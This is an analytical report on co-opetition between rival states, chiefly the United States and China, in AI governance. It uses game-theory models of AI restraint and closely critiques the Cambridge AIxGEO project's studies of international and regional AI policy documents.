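# Co-opetition in International AI Governance: How Rival States Might Compete and Cooperate at Once

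## What co-opetition means and how it reached AI governance

Co-opetition means competing and cooperating with the same party at the same time, usually on different matters. The word combines "cooperation" and "competition" and comes from business strategy, where it describes firms that share a cost or a technology while competing for the same customers. In AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements and institutions through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence, the term refers to proposals for rival states, above all the United States and China, to keep competing over AI while cooperating on some of its risks or uses. Writers disagree about whether states can do this as firms do, and much of the disagreement is about how much a state would gain by breaking an agreement.

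### From firms to states

Several people coined the word "co-opetition" independently. The Los Angeles Times ran an item under that title in 1937, and around 1992 Raymond Noorda of the software company Novell used the word for his firm's strategy. It became common in business after the business-school professors Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff published a book about it in 1996. *Co-opetition* (Nalebuff and Brandenburger, 1997) describes business as both war and peace at once, so neither metaphor is adequate alone. Firms fight their rivals over market share and their suppliers over cost, but a price war can leave every firm poorer. A company needs other companies to create value, and it competes with them over how to divide that value.

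In their example, The State, a newspaper in Columbia, South Carolina, was losing market share to the national paper USA Today, and had tried lower prices, more colour and more local news. Its large Sunday edition needed 50 percent more printing capacity than its weekday edition, so some of its presses stood idle for most of the week. USA Today had no weekend edition, so The State began printing it on weekdays, and the two papers went on competing for readers. Presumably USA Today could have hired another printer, so the deal gave it no advantage it could not have bought elsewhere. Another supplier is much harder to find for advanced technology than for printing.

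Co-opetition differs from a cartel because the parties keep competing, whereas a cartel's members cooperate in order to stop competing. Brandenburger and Nalebuff, in *The Rules of Co-opetition*, give several reasons why competitors would want such an arrangement: it saves duplicated effort, makes possible a project too big or too risky for one firm, and lets each party trade what it does well for what the other does well. They open with an example from the space race. President Kennedy proposed a joint moon mission to the Soviet leader Khrushchev in 1961 and again at the United Nations in 1963, but it never happened. The two countries did fly together in the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, but by then the Americans had already won the race to the moon. The case is good evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate, but weaker evidence that they can do so on the goal they are racing to reach.

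Scholars of international relations have since adopted the word. Leoni (2025), in *Coopetition in International Relations and the New Cold War*, observes that strong motives for conflict in the Cold War existed alongside restraint and even cooperation, and that this mixture kept the rivalry from turning into open war. In 2019 a Russian journal published a group of papers on China and the United States under the heading "Coo-petition", including Zhao and Guo's *A New Cold War?* (2019). Shambaugh (2019), in *US-China Relations at 40*, called the relationship "comprehensive competition with residual cooperation", and thought that areas of common interest had shrunk as areas of competition grew. He also pointed to ties that the Soviet Union and the United States never had. Trade between China and the United States rose from $2.3 billion in 1979 to $636 billion in 2017.

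Enforcement is the first of two things that change when the idea moves from firms to states. Nalebuff advises firms to protect themselves with contracts, performance guarantees and conditional penalties, according to Harvard Business Review's *When Collaborating with Competitors Makes Sense*, and courts can enforce those contracts. Even for firms, this protection is weaker across borders. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Co-opetition Without Borders* recommends more formal mechanisms for international partnerships, because differences in culture, trust and law make it riskier to share valuable knowledge. No court can make great powers such as the United States and China pay damages, so a bargain between them lasts only as long as each government prefers keeping it to breaking it.

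The other change is that a state may fear its rival's gain. A newspaper owner who earns a million dollars from a printing deal has little reason to mind if the other paper earns two million. A government in the same position might well refuse the deal, since its rival could spend the difference on weapons. Scholars of international politics use the term "relative gains" for what a state gains compared with its rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and advanced AI, gives the usual explanation for this fear, which is that states in a system with no central authority cannot count on help from others, so each tries to preserve its power relative to the rest.

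At the extreme, a contest is zero-sum. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two have nothing to cooperate about. Few contests between states are like that, and Shambaugh argues that competition is usually positive-sum because it pushes competitors to do better.

### Two games

Whether an agreement can hold without a court to enforce it depends on what each party stands to gain by cheating. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this problem. Suppose the United States and China can each either restrain some dangerous line of AI development or race ahead with it. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

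The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by betraying the other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 2, though both would get 3 if they held back. This can happen without either side being foolish or malicious, and a promise to hold back would not help, because each side would still do better by breaking it.

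Sheng (2025), in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, finds this structure at two levels in relations between the two countries. First, Washington has turned to deregulation and Beijing has long put development before governance, so each neglects rules that would benefit both. Second, distrust stops them from repairing the damage together, even if both can see that cooperation would be better. Sheng proposes a standing "strategic stability dialogue" in which the two governments trade interests openly and in small steps. If the table above is right, though, the dialogue would also have to change the numbers in it, for instance by making cheating easier to notice and less rewarding.

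The stag hunt comes from a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In the version that Babic and Wong (2026) apply to AI in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone.

| Stag hunt | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

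The only change is that a state that races while its rival holds back now gets 2 instead of 4. Racing is now the rabbit, a modest prize that does not depend on what the other side does. If China restrains itself, the best reply is now to do the same, but if China races, the best reply is still to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can improve its position by changing course alone, and both sides prefer mutual restraint, the stag.

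The choice between them depends on confidence. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average, against a certain 2 for racing, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. Wagman (2026) states the same condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writing that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. Her proposed pact would create that confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, without requiring trust. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is the rational choice for each state. That is false in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma,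 but it can be true in the stag hunt, or when the parties meet again and can punish a breach.

*A Theory of International AI Coordination* treats which game the two countries are in as the first question to settle, since the payoffs determine the game and the game determines how likely cooperation is. In the tables above, the answer depends on what a state earns by racing alone. If the winner of the race secures lasting economic and military dominance, the 4 is right and may even be too low. If the lead soon vanishes, or the winner ends up with a system it cannot control, even 2 is too high. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supports the lower number with evidence that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. On this view, a government that drops its safety rules to move faster would be giving up something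 permanent for an advantage that lasts months. But the figure shows only how fast a rival caught up in one period, and an advocate of racing can reply that a short lead is enough if it comes at the decisive moment.

Babic and Wong also describe AI competition as a stag hunt, but their argument is different and less convincing. They argue that more than one side can have the same AI model. OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, but anyone can download and run the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one person's use does not take the model away from another. This is true, and it weakens the comparison to a race for a single prize. But it does not settle the payoffs, because two countries that can both use a technology may still care a great deal about which of them has it first. A stag hunt requires that racing alone be worth less than joint restraint, and Babic and Wong mostly assert this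 without showing it.

Fear of a rival's gain can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each government in the stag hunt subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Joint restraint is now worth 1.5 to each, racing alone 2, joint racing 1, and restraining alone minus 1. Each government now does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If each subtracts all of its rival's payoff, the game becomes zero-sum. The technology is the same in every case, so two analysts may agree about what AI can do and still disagree about cooperation, because they differ on how much each state minds the other's success.

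A last concept, the security dilemma, explains how the confidence in a stag hunt can break down. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so both arm, even if both want only safety. Shambaugh saw a clear case in the two countries' armed forces, each of which trains for a possible war with the other. AI is prone to the same problem because a system that finds flaws in software is useful for both defence and attack, and an outsider can hardly tell which use its owner intends. Each precaution lowers the other side's estimate of *p*. Once both estimates fall below the threshold, both sides race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right to worry.

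### Why the idea suits AI

Co-opetition requires a rival worth bargaining with, and in AI the United States and China are each other's main rival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, describes them as the two countries building the most advanced systems and says each regards AI as critical to the contest for supremacy. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that any worldwide approach to safety depends on the two countries, though each sees the other as the problem.

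States have both commercial and military reasons to compete. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the automation of labour to become a source of economic strength, and warns that states could use AI to dominate their rivals. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race", and President Trump's epigraph called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Beijing published its own plan a few days later in the language of international cooperation. Emmie Hine, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, reads that language as partly conviction and partly diplomacy. Hine also shows how much the rivals depend on each other. China processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earth minerals, and the American company Nvidia holds 92 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. In 2025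 Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, as part of a deal in which Beijing eased its limits on rare earth exports. This is the older, commercial form of co-opetition, and it is weak evidence of whether the two countries would cooperate on the dangers of AI.

Danger is nonetheless the more common argument for cooperation. Castro (2025), in *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, names automated cyberattacks and models that help to design biological weapons as failures whose effects would cross borders. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, concludes that neither country can fully deal with AI's risks alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that rivals have also worked together on strategic technology to reduce the uncertainty that leads to unintended escalation and to share costs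 too great for one country. Of these motives, only cost-sharing closely resembles those of rival firms. Firms cooperate mostly to increase their total gains, whereas rival states would cooperate over AI mostly to avoid a common loss. A loss that has not happened yet is easier to doubt than the gain from a printing contract.

### The word and the positions

Most writers on AI share the idea of co-opetition without using the word. Brandenburger and Nalebuff use it, mainly of firms, and Leoni uses it of states. Sheng writes of "cooperative competition". Raimondo (2026), in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, and Castro use the verbs "compete" and "cooperate", as does *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Babic and Wong make their case with the stag hunt alone. Sheehan's term is "AI safety in parallel",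 and the AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge (AIxGEO) uses "domain-specific cooperation". For writers who don't use the word, co-opetition is this report's label, and their proposals differ more than a shared label suggests.

Four positions divide the field:

- **Cooperate by field of use.** AIxGEO would have rivals work together on AI in chosen fields, such as health or farming, without first agreeing on general principles.
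- **Compete on capability, cooperate on safety.** Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, wants her country to beat China on the technology and work with it on the risks, and Sheehan and Castro argue for versions of the same division.
- **Secure a lead or a credible threat first.** On this view a state should rely on its own strength, and on its power to deter a rival's bid for dominance, before it relies on anyone's restraint.
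- **Work through other states and institutions.** *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that where great powers cannot verify each other's commitments, technologically capable middle powers can mediate between them and certify what they do.

A government could combine several of these positions, and the United States and China already do so to some extent. In 2026, while their rivalry intensified, they upgraded their AI talks into a formal bilateral mechanism, as Zhang Yue noted in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*. The positions conflict mainly over what has to come first. According to AIxGEO, cooperation can begin where the stakes are low. Those who put strength first doubt that any bargain will hold until a rival has reason to fear the consequences of breaking it.

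## AIxGEO: cooperation field by field

The AI and Geopolitics Project, or AIxGEO, argues that rivals can begin to cooperate on AI in fields where neither has much to lose. It belongs to the Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, formerly the Bennett Institute. Verity Harding, the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, founded and directs the project. Aleksei Turobov leads its research, and the economist Diane Coyle co-writes its main papers. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, supports it with a grant.

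Turobov (2024) announced the project that April in *How geopolitical tensions are shaping the future of AI*. He planned to study hundreds of policy documents from international organisations and use their shared themes to identify possible coalitions. He also hoped for a "counter-narrative" to the story of an AI arms race. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO)*, the project exists to question that story and to "shift the policy debate towards a more cooperative future". AIxGEO is therefore a campaign as well as a research project, which is a reason to look closely at the evidence for its findings, though not to discount them.

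### The argument against the arms race

Turobov traces the arms-race story to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016, and to President Xi Jinping's announcement that China would be an AI superpower by 2030. The rivalry then spread to computer chips. By the figures Turobov cites, the United States contributes 39 percent of the value in the world's chip supply chain, its allies about 53 percent and China 6 percent. Governments that fear a break in this chain pay for factories at home, as the United States and the European Union have done. This spending disrupts trade further, which strengthens the case for more factories at home.

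Harding sees a similar loop in leaders' beliefs. Quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she calls the arms-race framing a self-fulfilling prophecy because leaders who think they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly. Since nobody knows where the finish line is, their only rule will be "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

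This could happen in a stag hunt, where talk of a race makes each government less confident that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma that confidence makes no difference, so describing the situation differently would help only if it also changed what the two sides stand to gain.

AIxGEO proposes domain-specific cooperation, in which governments choose a field where AI is useful to all of them, work through an organisation that already deals with that field, and keep sensitive subjects out of it. They would leave limits on frontier models for later. AIxGEO also predicts that early successes will build trust for harder subjects, but that claim needs separate evidence.

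### Five fields

Turobov, Coyle and Harding published *Moving beyond competition*, the project's first large study, in December 2024. They collected 714 documents issued by four organisations between 2016 and March 2024: 363 from the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies; 145 from the NATO military alliance; 143 from the World Trade Organization (WTO); and 63 from the United Nations. They used ChatGPT to help label passages by subject and group the labels into themes, then reviewed the results by hand. They then drew a network linking each organisation to the themes its documents dealt with. A theme linked to several organisations is possible common ground. The researchers published their dataset, so others can repeat the work, but they give no figure for how often they had to correct ChatGPT.

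As the researchers expected, the documents reflect the four organisations' different purposes, but the network also showed three clusters of common ground. The first covers ethical principles and risk management, the second covers practical policy on matters such as cybersecurity and the digital economy, and the third covers uses of AI in sectors such as health and farming. The researchers chose five fields for cooperation from these clusters.

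| Field | Why countries might cooperate | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | All of them face climate change | Better delivery routes raised a trucking company's fuel efficiency by 15 percent |
| Health | Medical AI improves with data from more populations | AI tools for tracking and diagnosing Covid-19 in Uganda |
| Education | They can share tools and keep control of their schools | Lessons fitted to each pupil's needs |
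| Agriculture | All of them need secure food supplies | Phone tools that help cotton farmers identify pests and follow prices |
| Cybersecurity | The same threats endanger all of them | NATO's decision that a cyberattack can trigger its mutual defence clause |

Turobov and colleagues introduce two terms for how the organisations fit together. "Strategic complementarity" means that bodies with different strengths add to one another's work without merging. In farming, the UN has development goals, the WTO has channels for trade in technology, and the OECD has policy expertise. "Distributed resilience" is the benefit they expect from having several centres of authority. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) explains that if a quarrel blocks one path, others stay open. That is true only if the paths fail for different reasons. The United States and China both belong to the UN and the WTO,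 so a serious break between them could block both at once.

Of the five fields, health has the best case for cooperation. An OECD paper in the study's appendix explains that many medical uses of AI would gain considerably from collaboration across borders, because a system trained on one population may work badly on another. Each country gains from the other's participation, much as the two newspapers did from sharing a printing press. The Ugandan project is also real cooperation, since Canada reported it to the WTO as part of its technology aid. But Canada and Uganda are donor and recipient, with no rivalry to overcome.

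Cybersecurity fits the proposal least well. The study's fields were chosen partly because they raise only limited security concerns, yet states use the same knowledge of software flaws to protect their own networks and to break into others. NATO's mutual defence clause, under which allies promise to help one another against an attacker, is cooperation within one camp, and a rival might see it as a threat.

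Some of the study's other evidence is weaker than it looks when checked against the sources listed in its appendix. The study credits the WTO with "comprehensive frameworks for circular economy priorities", but the quoted passage describes a single United Arab Emirates policy on using resources efficiently and does not mention AI. As evidence that AI and blockchain make farming more efficient, the study quotes a speaker at a WTO cotton meeting who said only that the EU would like to understand these technologies better. It also applies an OECD sentence about the benefits of sharing code and data to cybersecurity, but that sentence comes from a note on competition investigations. Each of these errors makes international cooperation on AI look more advanced than it does in the sources.

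The choice of organisations matters more than these slips. The OECD and NATO supplied 508 of the 714 documents (71 percent), and China belongs to neither. Agreement between them is mostly agreement among the United States and its friends, so it is weak evidence of whether Washington and Beijing could work together, the hard case for any theory of co-opetition.

### The regional forums

AIxGEO's next study went some way to correct this. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, examined 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024. They came from four forums with mainly non-Western members:

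- **APEC** (72 documents), the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose 21 member economies include the United States and China
- **ASEAN** (85), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- **The African Union** (99), which has 55 member states
- **The G20** (71), a group of major economies that also includes the United States and China

The researchers again used a language model for the first pass, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They counted a theme as a priority for a forum if it came up at least eight times. Ten themes passed this test in all four forums: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work and labour, climate and environment, and AI strategy. Another five, including cybersecurity and data governance, passed in three. The table gives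 the number of mentions for four of the shared themes.

| Theme | APEC | ASEAN | African Union | G20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital transformation | 44 | 27 | 66 | 29 |
| Transformative AI | 51 | 41 | 43 | 36 |
| Education and skills | 17 | 29 | 32 | 19 |
| Climate and environment | 24 | 21 | 19 | 22 |

Several of the shared themes, such as digital transformation and AI strategy, are so broad that almost any forum publishing dozens of AI policy documents would discuss them. Climate and education are more informative because a forum could easily have left them out. The study therefore names these two as the best places to start.

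The result supports only part of the earlier list of five fields. Environment and education are priorities in all four forums and cybersecurity is in three, but health and agriculture are in fewer than three. Yet Turobov wrote in 2026 that climate adaptation, pandemic preparedness and educational technology are among the priorities of every forum the project had analysed. The project's own list of NATO's themes includes neither health nor education.

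The forums differ a good deal in what they do about AI. APEC focuses mainly on trade and practical uses. *Beyond western paradigms* (Turobov, Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025) divides APEC's record into four phases. From 2015 to 2017 its members treated AI mostly as a threat to jobs, and then, up to 2020, as a source of growth. They began to develop rules in 2021, and by late 2024 they had moved on to uses such as scanning shipping containers. APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product under a regulator's supervision. It also encourages members to train one another, as South Korea has done for Peru.

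ASEAN tries to keep good relations with every large power. In 2024 its leaders issued a joint statement on AI with the United States, "noted" China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and agreed with India to cooperate on skills and infrastructure. Very small businesses employ about 117 million people in the region, more than larger formal firms do. Many of these workers have no contract and no employer that a regulator could inspect, a problem that Western rules mostly ignore. Turobov and colleagues conclude that governments must regulate the AI tool when there is no employer to regulate.

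The African Union's main concern is dependence. Its members fear that foreign companies will take African data, build AI with it abroad and sell the results back. Under the Union's data policy, states should protect and control the data that their national internet infrastructure generates or carries. The Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 and wants to help write global rules, though it still relies on partners such as the EU and UNESCO for training.

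The G20 works from general principles because its members could not agree on much else. In 2019 its leaders welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, separately examined 71 G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. Each presidency added topics, including finance under Germany, education under Argentina, labour rights under Italy, and tourism chatbots that can switch to disaster response under Indonesia. Turobov reports finding no language of competition, race or rivalry in the documents' passages on AI governance. He also admits that the G20 has hardly addressed the ownership of AI or the market power of the companies that make it. The larger study counts the same 71 documents, so they are not a second body of evidence.

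In the overall pattern, which the researchers call "pragmatic pluralism," each region builds rules around its own problems instead of choosing between American, Chinese and European models. This pattern led them to change their recommendation from cooperation by field to cooperation on particular challenges. For example, instead of agreeing on common rules for medical AI, countries would use AI together to prepare for a pandemic. The researchers expect negotiations over a global treaty on AI ethics to fail because values differ, whereas a project on flood prediction or literacy could start at once. For each subject, the forum with the most experience would lead and the others would adapt its work.

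A narrow project of this kind is easier to agree on and to judge, because the accuracy of a flood forecast can be checked. It also requires very little of a rival. Two governments could share flood forecasts for years without learning anything about each other's frontier models.

### Functional equivalence

Forums this different will not adopt the same rules, so AIxGEO proposes functional equivalence, its term for different rules that achieve the same governance outcome. If two systems protect people equally well, their governments can accept each other's rules without making them identical.

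The idea is aimed mainly at the EU, which lets personal data flow freely to another country once it judges that country's privacy protection adequate. Turobov and colleagues count only 16 such decisions in seven years. They blame a test that in effect requires the other country's law to be identical, and would instead require it to achieve the same result. But the EU's test is already closer to their proposal than they acknowledge. In the Schrems case of 2015, the EU's highest court ruled that a foreign system may use different means so long as its protection is "essentially equivalent". The small number of decisions may therefore reflect how hard it is to prove equivalence, even where the law does not demand identical rules.

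Transparency is the researchers' main example. All four forums want people to be able to understand AI systems and hold them to account, and each is supposed to have its own way of achieving this. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans and rejects an applicant. The table shows what the text quoted for each forum would do for her.

| Forum | What the quoted text asks for | What it gives the applicant |
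|---|---|---|
| APEC | Policymakers should consider carefully where AI should assist in decisions | Possibly an official who has thought about such uses |
| ASEAN | Disclosure of when an AI system is in use and what part it plays in a decision | Knowledge that AI was involved |
| African Union | AI that is ethical, trustworthy, safe, inclusive and in line with African culture | Nothing specific to her case |
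| G20 | Support for non-binding principles drawn from the OECD's | Whatever her government chooses to enact |

The quoted texts do not support Turobov's conclusion that all four approaches lead to AI decisions that the people affected can examine, contest and correct. Only ASEAN's mentions transparency, and under it the applicant would learn that AI was involved but not why it refused her or how to appeal. It also comes from a guide that firms follow voluntarily, although Turobov writes that ASEAN "mandates" disclosure. The G20's case is somewhat better than the quotation suggests, because the OECD principles behind it cover transparency. But governments are free to ignore those principles, so they give the applicant no right that she can use.

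Functional equivalence is still a reasonable idea, since countries do reach similar results by different means, and judging them by results is fairer than requiring identical rules. But this requires evidence about results. In the loan example, that would include how many people in each region learn that AI was used to judge them, how many can challenge the decision, and how often a challenge succeeds. AIxGEO has compared the forums' stated goals, so it is still a hypothesis that their rules achieve equivalent results.

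Bias is a more promising example than transparency. APEC would test systems in sandboxes, ASEAN asks those who deploy AI to build in safeguards, the African Union wants to close the social gaps that AI could widen, and the G20 calls for training data from many languages and cultures. These measures all concern the same problem, but they might work better together than apart. If so, they are complements, and a country that has only one of them cannot treat it as a substitute for another.

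Turobov and colleagues stretch the idea of functional equivalence too far when they apply it to data. APEC and the G20 favour free movement of data across borders, because their members include economies whose technology companies profit from it. The African Union and ASEAN lean towards local control. The researchers admit that the two views do not fit into a single framework, yet call them functionally equivalent because each answers its own members' needs. By that standard, any two policies would be equivalent if each served its own government's needs, even the policies of two states in an arms race. The researchers make a better practical suggestion, which is that countries keep control over most of their data and agree on limited "data bridges" for purposes such as climate research or pandemic response.

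### The 2026 anthology

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) brought the project's argument to a wider public. Alex Krook edited the collection, which appeared in June 2026. Its contributors and others had discussed a shorter version at a meeting in Cambridge that January. The twelve contributors include John Palfrey, president of the foundation that funds the project, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall.

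Harding accepts that nations will compete over AI, but she objects to the idea of an arms race because she thinks it encourages nationalism and pushes countries such as Britain to the margins. She prefers to compare AI to the space race, in which diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into one with rules. The best evidence for her comparison is the Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1967, while they were still racing to the moon. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit. But neither side needed such weapons to reach the moon, so the treaty did not require either to slow down. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the technology that countries are competing to develop.

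In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), Coyle argues that the arms race metaphor persists because observers mistake a contest between firms for one between nations. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, and their fight for market share is close to zero-sum. For a nation, she argues, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which can raise living standards in many countries at once. She adds that production already crosses borders extensively, since about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components. She therefore thinks countries other than the United States and China should not waste effort on choosing a side. They should find the weak points in their own supply of AI and repair them through government purchasing, competition law and support for open models. Vietnam, for example, backs a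 national technology company and local language models while keeping its foreign partnerships.

The strength of Coyle's argument depends on how closely AI resembles electricity, which took decades to raise productivity and gave no country lasting control over the others. She dismisses talk of superintelligence within a year as fanciful. But if AI can speed up its own development, a small lead could grow in a way that a lead in electricity never did. A government that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to race even if it does not confuse itself with a company.

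The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a news brief on the collection, summarises several of the other essays. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes how states become locked into competitions as much through pressure at home as through real need abroad. This is a problem for AIxGEO's remedy, because a joint farming project would do little to relieve political pressure in Washington or Beijing. Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, wants to shift attention from winning to safeguards. Computer Weekly reports that her model is aviation, where strict common standards have accompanied progress. However, a government can hide a failure in a secret AI programme, whereas aircraft accidents are public. Roy Austin, a civil rights lawyer at Howard University, warns that a race would erode civil rights and deepen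 inequality.

None of the essays, in these summaries, defends the arms-race framing, but some reject it more fully than others. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, the special envoys for the AI summit in Paris, reject the idea of any race, whereas Harding describes a different kind of race. Taro Kono, a former foreign minister of Japan, comes closest to disagreeing with the others. He draws on Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence if they grow complacent about new technology. His warning does not depend on an arms race, but it gives governments a reason to hurry.

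Ferguson (2026), writing from outside the project, disagrees more strongly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he sees two AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He writes that neither is meaningfully regulated and that the only limits on them are financial and physical. Coyle agrees with him about the companies but considers the race between states a misleading metaphor. Both could be right at different times, because describing the rivalry as a race could lead states to start racing. If that has already happened, governments will need to see each other's behaviour change before they accept a different description.

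### From documents to cooperation

AIxGEO's studies cover 1,041 documents in total, and Turobov sees in them an "architecture" of cooperation that Western governments have failed to notice. The main difficulty is that official documents record what governments were willing to endorse. A declaration on AI and climate does not show whether anyone paid for a project, shared data or changed a plan. The researchers' chief example of action coming before principles is the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals began using AI within months. But a hospital can use AI to decide which patients to treat first without cooperating with a hospital in a rival country.

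The lack of hostile language in the G20's documents is also weak evidence about whether the United States and China are in a race. The G20 works by consensus, so American and Chinese officials both have to accept the wording of a declaration. They would be unlikely to sign a text that called their countries rivals in a race, whether or not they were in one.

The project's earlier study allows a comparison with NATO and the WTO. NATO can speak freely about China because China is not a member, and in 2021 its deputy secretary general described "the most intense technological race" in recent history and probably in centuries. WTO documents from 2022 to 2024, the same years as the friendly G20 declarations, include reports on members' trade measures and record export restrictions on AI technologies. Whether a text uses the language of rivalry seems to depend on who has to approve it, and there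 is little sign that the G20 has shielded AI from the rivalry itself.

The forums are not fully independent of one another. Turobov argues that bodies facing similar problems came to similar priorities without negotiating, and that this makes their agreement more durable than a treaty. A treaty can collapse when relations sour or a new government takes office, but floods and droughts continue whoever is in power. Yet the forums share many members. Indonesia belongs to APEC, ASEAN and the G20, and the African Union is itself a member of the G20. They also borrow from one another and from Western governments. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD, and the sentence that *Pragmatic pluralism* quotes to show ASEAN's commitment to women comes from a joint statement with the United States. At least some of this convergence was negotiated, and a new US government could abandon the parts that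 Washington agreed to.

Even where the convergence is independent, the shared problem is what lasts. Countries can share priorities without ever working together on them, and some shared priorities make them compete. Turobov and colleagues describe the forums as competing to become centres of AI innovation. The forums all want the same investment, and what one attracts another may lose.

Much of the economic weight that *Pragmatic pluralism* assigns to a third path belongs to the United States and China, the two countries whose rivalry that path is meant to avoid. The paper's summary describes the four forums as a global majority that rejects the choice between the two countries and represents 62 percent of the world's GDP. Later in the paper, as in Turobov's earlier article on APEC, 62 percent is the share of APEC alone, and the United States and China produce over half of APEC's output.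 The four forums' combined share must be higher than 62 percent, since the paper puts the G20 by itself at 85 percent.

The researchers reply to four objections they chose themselves. One is that pluralism is just fragmentation. They answer that the rules of plural systems, unlike those of fragmented ones, can be translated into each other's terms. This translation still has to be done, and they propose a formal mechanism for it. Another objection is that pluralism will lead to a race to the bottom. They answer that firms also look for skilled workers and good government, and that the African Union and ASEAN have been writing rules rather than promoting a lack of them. This is plausible, but the evidence again comes mostly from what the forums have published about themselves.

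Another objection is that the forums cannot enforce anything. Turobov and colleagues reply that training is itself a form of enforcement, because a country without qualified staff cannot carry out complex safety checks however severe the penalty. This is surely right for many countries, and it is one of the study's more useful ideas. But it does not help with the United States and China, which have the staff but might not want to comply. In reply to admirers of the EU's stricter laws, the researchers argue that governments are more likely to carry out rules they helped to write. They credit the regional frameworks with high rates of implementation but do not give the rates, which weakens their reply.

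Turobov has a better answer to the complaint that documents are only words. He grants that technical collaboration on the ground may be limited, but argues that agreed texts narrow what governments can later propose and give them something to return to when tensions ease. The OECD's principles support his argument. They had no legal force in 2019, but national strategies were referring to them within five years. The forums also give rivals a chance to meet. At the 2023 APEC summit, the American president spoke with Xi about the impact of AI. Such texts and meetings take little effort and may prove useful later, which is a sensible reason to keep the forums going even if they have not yet changed what either power does.

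The United States tested this hope when it boycotted the 2025 G20 summit. Turobov and colleagues argue that the boycott "paradoxically" demonstrates the forum's value, because members continued to engage on technical matters. But the G20's main advantage over NATO and the OECD as a place for rival powers to cooperate was that those powers attended. If the forum's value is demonstrated whether or not they all attend, it is hard to see what would count as failure.

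## Compete on capability, cooperate on safety

Sheehan, Raimondo and Castro would start with frontier models, which AIxGEO would leave for later. They would have the United States and China share some knowledge about making AI safer while competing to build the best AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and proposes bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums as a first step. This cooperation assumes that countries can share knowledge about safety without revealing much about capability.

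### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives the fullest account of this position. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country keeps advancing AI while reducing its risks, because it believes its own security requires this whatever the other does. The most important decisions are therefore domestic and will follow national and political self-interest. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, so he treats them as a bonus.

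If a laboratory finds that a model will help with a biological weapon and fixes the problem, its own country is safer whether or not the rival runs the same test. Neither country gains by cheating, so this is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. But if a safeguard would delay a model by six months, the government has to consider what its rival will do in that time, and the incentive to cheat returns. Sheehan's approach therefore suits tests and safeguards that take little time, and is much less useful for measures that would slow a country down.

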